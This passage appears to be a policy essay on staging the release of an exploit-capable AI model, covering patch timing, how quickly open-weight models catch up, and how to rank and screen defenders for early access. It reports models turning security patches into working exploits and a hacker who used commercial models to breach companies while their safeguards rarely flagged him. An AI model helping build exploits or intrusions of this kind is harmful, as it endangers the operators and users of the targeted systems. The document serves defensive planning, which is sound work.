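Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, estimated the capability rates from benchmark results. The spread between their estimates determined the random draws. That spread probably understates the real uncertainty, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

The panel's rate of 0.29 per week, which implies an average of 3.4 weeks per patch, can be compared with a measurement. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. From 21 Windows patches, without the source code, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at roughly $2,000 each. The share of patches it could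 exploit was broadly similar to 0.29, but it needed hours instead of a week and could work on many patches at once. Faster attackers make a simultaneous release look worse, but they also limit what a head start can protect once a patch is public.

The assumed installation rate also looks too optimistic. Landolt and colleagues took an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw and treated it as the time until *everyone* has the patch. If users install it at a steady rate over those nine weeks, the average user would be safe after four and a half weeks rather than nine.

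The defender in the game can also see exactly how far the attacker has got and time patches accordingly. Landolt and colleagues concede that this gives the defender an unrealistic advantage, but argue that the benefit of early access comes from the capability gap, not the extra information. That seems right about the direction of the result, but I would not rely on it for the number of weeks.

The game's biggest simplification is that a single defender protects everything, whereas Glasswing's first two rounds reached only about 200 organisations. If the recipients protect a share *s* of what is at risk, everyone else still has the old model, and so do their attackers. In the game, that leaves them about as well off as a public release would. A 24-week window improves welfare by 3.48 when the defender protects everything, so the gain shrinks to 3.48 × *s*, while the delay still reduces welfare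 by 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. A 24-week wait therefore does more harm than good when *s* is below about 34%, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile. The exact threshold means little because it depends on the game's invented penalty for delay. But a list of recipients who protect very little can justify only a short wait.

A leak to attackers ends the defenders' head start early, but the public still waits for the full restriction period. If attackers have a chance *q* of obtaining the model each week, a restriction of *W* weeks gives defenders an average head start of (1 − (1 − *q*)^*W*)/*q* weeks. When *q* is 5%, a 24-week restriction gives them about 14 weeks. Extending it to 48 weeks adds only about four more, while the public waits twice as long. When *q* is 10%, a 24-week restriction gives defenders only about nine weeks.

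These leak rates are hypothetical, and the harm from a leak depends heavily on who gets the model. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April reportedly did not attack anyone with it, but a criminal group might have done so immediately. Still, each extra recipient tends to raise both *s* and *q*. Adding one makes sense if protecting its systems is worth more than the time everyone else may lose as a result.

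### A patch pipeline in weeks

Suppose a recipient finds a serious flaw on the first day of a head start. Confirming the flaw takes one week, writing a fix takes two, testing it takes one, and waiting for a scheduled release takes two, so the patch comes out after six weeks. Users then install it steadily over nine weeks. Attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as they have the new model. The table measures exposure in full weeks, where one full week is equivalent to every user being vulnerable for one week or half of them for two.

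| Head start | Users patched when it ends | Exposure if attackers need the new model | Exposure if an older model can exploit the published patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.5 weeks | 10.5 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 0% | 6.5 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 22% | 2.7 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 67% | 0.5 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| 16 weeks | 100% | None | 4.5 weeks |

If attackers need the new model, the first eight weeks remove about three-quarters of the exposure and the last four remove very little. A head start helps only until the patch comes out if an older model can use the patch to work out an exploit, so lengthening it from eight weeks to 16 doesn't reduce the exposure from this flaw.

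The more favourable column was closer to the truth in spring 2026, but not by October. In spring, Xiao and colleagues found that Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model in their tests, built only two Firefox exploits with its safeguards off, and that no public model built a complete Windows exploit. In October, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to turn Firefox fixes into one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in the source code, but Mozilla had not yet shipped them to users. The median time between those two steps was 19 days in Xiao and colleagues' sample.

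Installing updates faster helps in cases where a longer head start does not. If users took two weeks to install an update instead of nine, the 4.5 weeks in the last column would fall to one. Microsoft's automatic patching service typically offers an update to 90% of enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Medical devices and industrial control systems often have to wait for a fixed maintenance period, so they can need a much longer head start than browsers do.

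The example also follows only one flaw, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that maintainers had patched only 75 by 22 May, more than six weeks after Glasswing began, and that several asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not design fixes fast enough. A flaw at the back of the queue may not enter the pipeline until the head start is nearly over.

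### How long attackers stay behind

A developer can choose how long to restrict its own model, but defenders' head start ends sooner if attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. Open-weight models are the main concern because anyone can remove their safeguards and developers can't recall them after release.

Several organisations have tried to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the two on short tasks and on simulated networks. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) uses an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. AISI published the most recent test, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, on 8 December 2026.

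| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of 6–7 months before | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |

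CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. AISI put the lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and says the shorter lag it measured in July has broadly held since.

Four to seven months is 17 to 30 weeks, which is long enough for the 12-week window in the game and possibly for the 24-week one. Mythos Preview fits this range, since Anthropic announced it in April and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed like the later Mythos 5. Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

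Recipients get less than the whole period. An organisation that joined Glasswing in June missed the first eight weeks, which would leave it between 9 and 22 weeks. That might be enough time to deal with one flaw in well-maintained software, but it is unlikely to be enough for many.

A single average also hides large differences between skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, beating the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit-building, it scored 54.4%, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, according to figures collected by the programmer jyn in *a year to fix security*. By these scores, attackers with open-weight models had caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting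 them.

A reassuring test result can also go out of date quickly. In July, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported a score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Kimi K3's successor came out three months later and matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. The tests were different, so the results don't show how much the successor improved on K3, but a developer relying on the July score would have expected more time than it got.

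It is harder to predict when closed rivals will catch up. In April, CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump that month. A closed rival erodes defenders' head start less than an open-weight one does, provided its developer also restricts dangerous uses.

Developers of open-weight models can also stage a release, but only before they publish the weights. Z.ai said it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. In the pipeline above, writing the patch takes longer than two weeks.

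### The adaptation buffer, and whether restriction does anything

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widespread an adaptation buffer. During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. A buffer is broader than a head start because much of the preparation doesn't require access to the new model. For example, a water company can train its staff, and a government can plan how to recover from a large attack.

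Toner argues for treating the period as temporary because, although training the best model keeps getting more expensive, reaching any *fixed* level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. Someone who wants to break into a power grid only needs a model that is good enough for the job. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. Permanent restriction would therefore require more and more surveillance while achieving less and less. Toner still favours modest delays, and also wants earlier warning of what is coming so that defenders can start preparing sooner.

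One objection to staging a release is that attackers may not have to wait. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ability to attack comes from a whole system: the model, the tools around it and the way somebody directs them. In the paper's experiment, a tiny model inside a hand-built set of tools found every flaw planted in a test program, but it found almost none without the hand-built parts. According to Aspen Digital, the security researcher Niels Provos used good tooling to replicate some of Mythos' findings with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were on general sale.

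In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". His main example is a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren thinks an open-weight model on the hacker's own computer would now do as well.

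He is probably right about ordinary hacking, which restricting the newest model would not stop. The case for restriction concerns attacks that older models cannot carry out. Xiao and colleagues gave every model the same tools and the same Windows patches, and only the restricted one produced complete exploits. Better tools might have narrowed that difference, but building them takes expertise that many attackers lack. In Riegler and colleagues' experiment, most of the skill came from the hand-built parts. Replicating a published finding may also be easier than making it first. Even Riegler and colleagues call restriction "necessary but not sufficient".

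Restricting access still gives defenders time against attackers who have neither an equivalent model nor the skill to do without one. Ee and Kraprayoon agree but worry about how defenders will use it. They compare restriction to China's Covid-19 lockdowns, which held the virus back for two years. Too few elderly people were effectively vaccinated in that time, so many people died when the policy ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments and companies to turn models into usable tools and send engineers to organisations that have none, as part of a strategy they call differential access.

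Something like this may have happened in October 2026, when a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes it as the point when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, but also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. A rise in disclosures is ambiguous because it can mean that defenders are finding more flaws or that attackers are. Either way, much repair work remained six months after Glasswing began.

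### When to start, widen and stop

The evidence supports some fairly specific rules, though the numbers in them are judgements.

1. Stage the release only if the new model is clearly better at building exploits than anything attackers can already get, with good tools on both sides of the comparison. A rating such as the "Critical" one that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra measures how dangerous a model is, and does not settle whether attackers have an equivalent. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Riegler and colleagues describe, has a suitable baseline: a jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result on a reasonable timescale and in an equivalent setup.

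2. Announce an end date at the start. Twelve weeks is a reasonable first period, since it matches the shorter result in the game and gets most users patched in the example above. An extension should depend on a list of particular unfinished patches, and should rarely take the total beyond 24 weeks, because by then open-weight models may well have caught up.

3. Tell the defenders left out what the model can do and when they will get it. They can use the time to list their equipment, speed up their updates and test their backups, and none of that increases the risk of a leak.

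4. Widen access when maintainers can keep up with the reports. While the queue of confirmed but unfixed flaws is growing, more recipients searching for flaws will mostly make it longer, so the next places should go to people who write, test or install patches. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defender's rates for testing and writing patches had the most influence on whether attacks succeeded.

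5. End the restriction early if an open-weight model matches the new one at building exploits, if a rival puts an equivalent on sale without effective safeguards, or if a hostile group steals the weights. From then on, the delay mainly holds back defenders. A leak that the developer can shut off, like the one in April, is a reason to repair the access controls and carry on. Ending the restriction also need not mean removing the safeguards: the developer can release the model with them in place and keep identity checks for the version that refuses less.

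## Ranking defenders by the harm their access would prevent

A developer that stages a release will have many more suitable defenders than it can admit at first. In May 2025, eleven months before Project Glasswing began, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a method for choosing among them. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* calls the strategy differential access, which means shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The method is good for sorting defenders into broad types but gives a developer little help in deciding between, say, a browser maker and a waterworks. A rough formula is useful for that decision, as long as nobody relies on it too heavily.

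### Six steps and three approaches

The developer first assesses what its model can do, on a scale borrowed from AISI that runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall score is its highest in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5. The developer then sets a goal, assesses the defenders who could serve it, and chooses one of three approaches to access. The last two steps implement that choice through organisational measures, such as training and discounts, and technical measures, such as identity checks and monitoring.

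A specific goal narrows the choice of who should get access. A developer that only wants fewer flaws in open-source software could justify giving access to almost any programmer. If it wants to catch flaws while people are still writing the code, the obvious recipients are open-source developers and the platforms they work on. If it wants to clean up software already in use, it needs security researchers who can search a lot of old code.

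The three approaches range from open to closed. Promote Access suits lower-risk models. The developer gives most people access and focuses on getting important defenders to use the model. Manage Access is for riskier models and sorts users into tiers. Deny by Default is for models that could, for example, give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Even then, IAPS wants a few defenders to benefit, because a hostile government might build or steal a similar model while everyone is unprepared.

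The framework includes a sample set of tiers for Manage Access:

| Tier | Who | What they can do | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keystone defenders, such as makers of operating systems and major security vendors | Use the full model with minimal safeguards, even to automate attacks | They can use it well and guard it well, and an attack on them would do great damage |
| 2 | Smaller vendors of infrastructure security, start-ups, managed security providers, researchers | Write a demonstration exploit, but not plan a campaign against a named target | They are harder to vet, and fewer people depend on each of them |
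| 3 | Everyone else | Use the model with its ordinary safeguards | None given |

OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Blue resemble the first two tiers. Both include only companies that sell security to places like hospitals and water utilities, not the hospitals or utilities themselves.

### How the framework rates a defender

IAPS rates each defender on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the defender, because other organisations rely on its software or security services or because it keeps a service such as the power supply running. Maturity is how well the defender protects itself and how readily its staff could use the model.

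Keystone defenders score high on both. They include the makers of operating systems, the big cloud and security companies, and government agencies such as CISA. Apple alone had 2.35 billion active devices when the framework came out. A break-in at such a supplier can harm as many people as its patches protect. Malicious code that attackers slipped into an update from the software company SolarWinds reached 18,000 organisations.

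One of the framework's four model schemes is a "rapid response force" of keystone defenders, who would use new models to test their own code before releasing it. The framework mentioned Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation in connection with this scheme, and Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the framework, point out that all three became Glasswing partners. But large technology companies already have strong commercial reasons to adopt good security tools, as the framework notes, so giving them priority mostly brings forward work that they would have done later.

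Low-maturity critical actors matter as much to the public but cannot easily use the model. The framework's main example is the energy sector, where many operators run control systems designed decades ago, keep them cut off from outside networks, and have no AI experts. They may also have to document changes for a regulator. The framework therefore advises developers to focus on the firms that make and install the operators' equipment and monitor their networks, rather than on the operators themselves. In the "accelerator", another of the model schemes, these firms get early access and higher usage limits, while the government provides test sites and helps operators adopt the resulting products.

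Force multipliers come second in priority. They are less critical themselves but good at finding flaws in other people's software, and they include independent researchers, universities and research centres such as MITRE. A third scheme, much like OpenAI's Trusted Access, would let perhaps tens of thousands of researchers write demonstration exploits once they pass an identity check. Because force multipliers are numerous and hard to supervise, they would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

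The framework's detailed rules fit low-maturity critical actors badly. A developer should give advanced access only to defenders that meet baseline standards for security, compliance and capacity to adopt AI, and then put low-maturity critical actors in the first group among those that pass. But "low maturity" largely means lacking that capacity, so many would fail the baseline. The tests of criticality also suit them badly, because they cover market share, international reach, how many organisations depend on the candidate for security, and its place in the supply chain. A city's only water company would do poorly on most of these, although a million people may drink its water.

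One of the framework's charts puts maturity multiplied by criticality on a single axis. Suppose a developer scored each from 1 to 5. A water utility with a criticality of 5 and a maturity of 1 would get 5 points, and so would a freelance researcher with a criticality of 1 and a maturity of 5. In the text, however, IAPS ranks defenders like the utility above defenders like the researcher. The chart is only an illustration, but a developer who used it as a scoring sheet would get a different order from the one IAPS recommends.

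The framework is more useful where it matches a model's capabilities to the defender's job. A model that is good at spotting intrusions will help a national emergency response team more than a lone researcher looking for software flaws. A small organisation's general IT administrator gains most from help with routine security work. A utility that cannot rewrite its suppliers' software may gain little from Mythos Preview's best-known ability, finding software flaws.

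### Reach, consequence and time to recover

In June 2026 Ee and Kraprayoon proposed a simpler way to decide who needs help first: a developer can rank defenders by reach or by consequence. Ranking by reach favours cloud companies and managed security providers because they already serve many customers. Ranking by consequence favours operators of energy, water, transport and communications systems, where a successful attack does the most damage. Anthropic's test of whether an attack could affect 100 million people mostly measures reach.

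Ee and Kraprayoon also consider how long a service takes to come back. A grid with good fail-safes may recover in hours, while a damaged rail line or water plant could take days. Recovery time can matter more than the size of the initial loss. Suppose losing either power or water costs a city $50 million a day. Six hours without power would cost $12.5 million, and four days without water would cost $200 million.

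They suggest starting with the US government's list of National Critical Functions to decide which services count. CISA (2019) drew it up to identify functions whose loss would debilitate the country's security, economy or public health. The usual American definition of critical infrastructure is much broader and includes shopping malls. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the list has 55 functions in four groups: connect (9), distribute (9), manage (24) and supply (13).

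CISA's *National Critical Functions* is limited as a ranking tool because it lists "Supply Water" and "Transmit Electricity" beside "Provide Housing" and "Educate and Train", with no order of importance. It also names functions rather than organisations. GAO described CISA as still breaking each function down, for example from "supply water" to public water systems and then to treatment plants. A developer would need that finer level of detail to pick a recipient. The list does include "Conduct Elections", which falls outside Ee and Kraprayoon's emphasis on energy, water, transport and communications.

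Some of the best candidates serve many functions. Ee and Kraprayoon mention LiteLLM, a software package that many AI agent tools depend on. Attackers inserted malicious code into it to steal the credentials of anyone who installed it. Network equipment is another shared weakness, since the four most exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks. Ee and Kraprayoon would turn to hardware after software. Hardware flaws are rare, but a faulty chip can stay in service for decades, and preparing a workaround before attackers know about the flaw is much easier than adding one afterwards.

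### A formula for comparing candidates

Reach, consequence and recovery time all affect how much harm an attack would do. A developer also needs to know how much of that harm access would prevent, and the following formula, offered only as an illustration, combines the two questions:

benefit = expected harm × preventable share × deployable share

*Expected harm* is the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage, including damage to customers and the public. The *preventable share* is the part of that harm that access would prevent if every resulting fix were put in place. The *deployable share* is the proportion of those fixes that the recipient can put in place in time. The figures below are invented.

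| Candidate | Expected harm | Preventable share | Deployable share | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology firm | $5 billion | 0.05 | 0.9 | $225 million |
| Supplier of firmware for utilities | $900 million | 0.3 | 0.8 | $216 million |
| Water utility on its own | $200 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | $6 million |
| Water utility with staff support | $200 million | 0.3 | 0.6 | $36 million |

Firmware is the software built into a device such as a pump controller. Giving the firmware supplier access would prevent almost as much harm as giving it to the technology firm, even though the supplier's expected harm is less than a fifth of the firm's. The firm already has a large security team and other good models, so early access adds little to what it would have found anyway. Far fewer people have probably examined the specialised firmware. The utility ranks last mainly because it can deploy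 only a tenth of its fixes, and with support its benefit is six times as large.

Estimating the expected harm is difficult but possible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks cyberattacks into steps and estimates the risk with and without AI, accounting for how many attackers there are and how often they try. This can show which step holds attackers back, and therefore where a defence would do the most good.

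Murphy and Stone (2025) explain in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that past attacks are a poor guide to how much harm a defender's access would prevent. Many badly defended organisations have escaped so far because skilled attackers were scarce and had better-paying targets. AI makes each extra attack cheaper, so a utility's clean record may only mean that nobody had attacked it yet. Its security budget is also a poor guide, since companies rarely pay for the harm that a breach does to outsiders.

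Published loss estimates at least help check the scale. The Record reported an estimate that an attack on Charlotte Water, a utility in North Carolina, could cost at least $132 million a day in lost revenue. The table's $200 million would correspond to a 10% chance of an outage there lasting about 15 days. That is high even for a large utility, and more than 97% of America's 156,000 public water systems serve fewer than 10,000 customers, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. Dollar losses also give too little weight to illness and to poor towns, so a developer should record expected deaths and injuries separately instead of converting them to dollars.

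The share of harm that access to a model would prevent is easy to overestimate. The IAPS framework reviews five attacks or campaigns against infrastructure, including the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, and classes all five as wholly or mostly the result of bad configuration. In three of them, no major software flaw played a part. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* describes the same pattern in attacks on industrial controllers that utilities had left reachable from the internet. Some of these attacks led to boil-water notices and manual operation. Utilities do not need an unreleased model to follow CISA's advice, which SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports was to disconnect equipment that does not need to be online, change default passwords and patch what the manufacturer still supports.

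But a model can check settings as well as code. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities access, technical help and up to $1 million in free credits, and says teams reviewed configurations and confirmed fixes while water service continued. A preventable share of 0.3 might be fair for a utility that uses its access this way, though 0.1 seems closer for one that only looks for software flaws.

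### How easily the order changes

The technology firm leads the supplier by $9 million, much less than the uncertainty in either figure. If access prevented 4.8% of the firm's expected harm instead of 5%, the two would tie. Larger changes in a single assumption can rearrange the whole list:

| What changes | Technology firm | Firmware supplier | Utility with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $225 million | $216 million | $36 million |
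| Access prevents 4% of the firm's harm, not 5% | $180 million | $216 million | $36 million |
| Only 32% of the supplier's customers install its fixes in time | $225 million | $69 million | $36 million |
| Access prevents 10% of the utility's harm, not 30% | $225 million | $216 million | $12 million |
| The utility's expected harm is $1 billion | $225 million | $216 million | $180 million |

The case of slow customers matters most, because the argument for starting with suppliers depends on how quickly their customers install fixes. The supplier's deployable share of 0.8 makes sense as a share of fixes released, but those fixes protect nobody until the utilities install them. The 32% is the share of businesses in a UK government survey, cited by Murphy and Stone, that had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Some of those businesses may not follow their policy, and utilities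 may well be slower than other businesses. An operating system that updates itself has much less of this problem. A developer choosing between two suppliers should therefore ask how their customers get updates, and might make faster delivery a condition of access.

A second calculation estimates how reliable the ranking is. Suppose that each input is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) and that the errors are independent. The technology firm then has about a 51% chance of being a better choice than the supplier. The supplier has about an 85% chance of being better than the supported utility, and about a 98% chance of being better than the unsupported one. When one candidate's score is ten times as high as another's, it is the better choice about 91% of the time. So the formula can sort candidates into broad bands, with scores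 in each about ten times those in the band below. Within a band, the developer may as well choose on other grounds, such as which sectors or countries it has left out.

The benefits also overlap. Some of the harm counted under the firmware supplier happens at water utilities, so once the supplier has fixed its product and the utilities have installed the fix, giving each utility access would prevent less harm. Similarly, two recipients searching the same open-source library will find many of the same flaws. A developer should therefore recalculate after each round of choices rather than follow its initial ranking. It also has to subtract the expected harm from a recipient misusing or leaking the model, which the formula leaves out.

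### The most exposed are often the least able

Murphy and Stone call organisations that invest heavily in security and can change quickly "leading-edge", and those that rely on old software and understaffed security teams "trailing-edge". In the same UK survey, 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Cheaper attacks will do the most harm to trailing-edge organisations, which will also benefit least from an unreleased model, at least if the developer gives them access without further help.

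The shortage of skilled people is only part of the reason. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security risks in critical infrastructure, reports that promising AI defences often require full access to the model, well-labelled data, intrusive testing, frequent retraining, or permission to intervene automatically. Operators of water plants and hospital networks often cannot allow these things. They need to know how quickly the system will detect a problem, what happens when it is wrong, and who has authority to act during an incident. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that frontier AI tools are still unreliable and hard to validate.

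Patching may be the wrong remedy. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that hospitals and utilities have to keep their systems running all day, so patching every flaw would be disruptive and often unnecessary. They want AI systems that recommend other protections when a patch is not feasible. One example would be cutting a vulnerable controller off from the office network. A developer that counts only installed patches will underestimate what these recipients can do.

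The Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot with American water utilities shows how little a free offer achieves by itself. The pilot offered a free course on basics such as passwords, software updates and phishing, with a free coach. Of the 113 utilities that expressed interest, 72 began the course and 43 finished. It was meant to take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer. Asked what might stop them from applying what they had learned, respondents most often cited a lack of security staff (26 responses) and a lack of money (24). Some were their utility's only employee. Getting useful work out of a model that writes exploits is surely harder than finishing that course.

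Ranking defenders by present benefit gives the first places to organisations that can use them, which are mostly large and already well defended, while ranking by exposure gives them to organisations that may never log in. The usual argument for ranking by present benefit is that the head start is short and an unused place protects nobody. Both points are right, but the argument assumes that a recipient's deployable share is fixed, and the water utility's rose from 0.1 to 0.6 because somebody sent staff.

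A developer therefore needs to rank defenders separately for access and for support. In the example, supporting the utility adds $30 million of benefit. Support would add at most $25 million at the technology firm, which already deploys 90% of its fixes, and $27 million at the supplier if it raised the share of fixes deployed from 80% to 90%. The utility ranks last for access but narrowly first for support. The exact order means little because the figures are invented, but the example shows that the two rankings can differ.

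### What support would have to look like

Practitioners have complained that the industry talks about access but neglects staffing. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, urges governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable AI, authorised testing and hands-on support. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) quotes unimpressed security specialists. Wolfgang Goerlich counted 116 signatories and said, "Not one hospital or water utility signed." Summer Craze Fowler asked who at a local water company would build the controls that an unpredictable AI system needs.

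Errol Weiss, security chief of the healthcare sector's information-sharing body, is less sceptical. He told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidised access could help bring essential capabilities to the "last mile". He and Fowler may both be right if the subsidy pays for people as well as computing.

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to fund engineers to work inside under-resourced organisations, much as the software company Palantir places engineers with its defence customers. A more ambitious version would be a national service programme that trains people and steers them towards such employers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a volunteer effort that began on 3 September 2026, gives specialists 100 days to help small and rural operators.

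The evidence that such help works is weaker than its supporters suggest. The Cyber Readiness Institute reports that 76.7% of the utilities with a coach completed its course, against 23.3% of those without. These cannot be completion rates, because 76.7% of the 60 coached utilities is 46, and only 43 utilities finished in total. The percentages do match the makeup of those 43 if 33 had a coach and 10 did not. If that is what was reported, 55% of the coached utilities finished and 83% of the others did, perhaps because the more confident ones declined a coach. Either way, the pilot does not show that coaching raised completion, and the example's increase from 0.1 to 0.6 is still an assumption. A developer could test that assumption cheaply by sending engineers to only some of the utilities that ask and comparing the results.

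OpenAI's subsidies cover much of the cost of access for those who qualify, but running the model is expensive after the credits end. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want agreements with developers to cover cheaper models too. For a hospital with thousands of devices to check, a cheap model that covers all of them may prevent more harm than an expensive one that covers a few. IANS suggests that short-staffed teams start with a tool that prioritizes vulnerabilities.

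Governments can also pay for products that the market is slow to supply. Small utilities and hospitals are a fragmented group of customers, so security companies have little reason to build for them. Ee and Kraprayoon cite an American health research agency that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals' systems. One team is making a digital copy of a whole hospital's systems, where a mistake harms no patients. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest that governments commit in advance to buying tools that meet a set standard. Both approaches take time, so they will help more with the next staged release than with the present one.

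**Managed security providers.** These companies monitor and protect other organisations' networks for a fee. They are probably the only realistic route to access for the smallest operators. For a town waterworks with an expected harm of $1 million and the same shares as the utility in the example, access alone would prevent $30,000 of harm and supported access $180,000, which may not cover an engineer's time and the running of the model. A provider that looks after 1,000 such waterworks can spread that cost. If it deploys half the fixes, giving it access would prevent $150 million of harm, enough to put it in the same band as the technology firm.

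OpenAI has partly done this, with partners offering its Daybreak models through more than 35 products and services. But a provider concentrates risk as well as benefit, because an attacker who breaks into it may reach many of its customers at once, as happened with SolarWinds. A provider also serves whoever pays, so a developer that gives one priority because of the small utilities it could protect should ask how many it actually protects, and make continued access depend on the answer.

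**Testing as a service.** The framework's fourth scheme is for the most dangerous models. The developer or a government keeps the model to itself, uses it to attack defenders' systems with their permission, and tells them what it found. The recipient needs no AI staff and holds no model that could be stolen. IAPS designed the scheme with keystone defenders in mind, but it might suit a hospital at least as well. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that the US government start with automated test attacks on its own networks. CISA could then offer the same tests to infrastructure operators and local governments.

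A test only produces a list of problems, which someone still has to fix. In the formula, it can raise the preventable share without raising the deployable share, so a test with no follow-up may leave a small utility hardly any safer. The testers also need access to sensitive systems, and a careless test can stop a pump. An organisation may also worry that an intelligence service would keep the flaws secret for its own use, or that a regulator would punish it for them. Whoever runs the testing service would have to resolve both concerns before asking hospitals to sign up.

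IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends grants, training and direct defensive services modelled on those CISA already runs. According to S&P Global, an American executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to make AI security tools easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get.

Whoever provides the support will have to seek out many of the recipients. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Concerns Related to Drinking Water Systems* (2024) reports an external, non-intrusive scan of 1,062 water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. The scan found serious weaknesses in 97 of them, which together serve about 26.6 million people. A scan like this costs little and finds utilities that would never have applied. A trade association may be better than an AI company at persuading them to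 accept help. More than half of the utilities that associations recruited to the Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot finished the course, compared with a third of those recruited in other ways.

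## Screening out recipients who could turn the model on rivals

Ranking defenders by the harm they could prevent assumes that they will use the model for defence. Some applicants would also use it to break into other people's systems, and people who can repair important software can usually attack it too. One rule, from a 2026 online discussion of Project Glasswing, is to give the model first to credible defenders of the common good and withhold it from those likely to use it against their rivals.

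That is a sensible default, because secure public software mostly helps people who use it to talk and trade, and hinders spies and saboteurs. But an assessor could not apply the rule as it stands, because nearly every applicant will claim to serve the common good. An intelligence agency, for example, may sincerely believe that it serves the common good by breaking into a hostile state's networks.

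### Questions an assessor can answer

An assessor can check what work an applicant organisation does, how it has behaved before, and what would happen to it if it cheated, though nobody can check its intentions directly.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does it break into systems without their owners' consent, as a legal mandate or a business? | Founding law, product list, job advertisements | The attacking unit shares staff or computers with the team that is applying |
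| What has it done with powerful tools before? | Court rulings, sanctions, forensic research, references from software maintainers | Attacks on journalists or competitors, or flaws it knew about and never reported |
| Who gains from the work? | A list of the software it will search, and its customers | It earns more while a flaw stays open |
| Will everyone affected get the fix? | Disclosure policy, past reports to maintainers | Only paying customers get it, or a government hears first |
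| Who could punish misuse? | Contract, regulator, courts with jurisdiction | The only body with that power is the applicant or its client |

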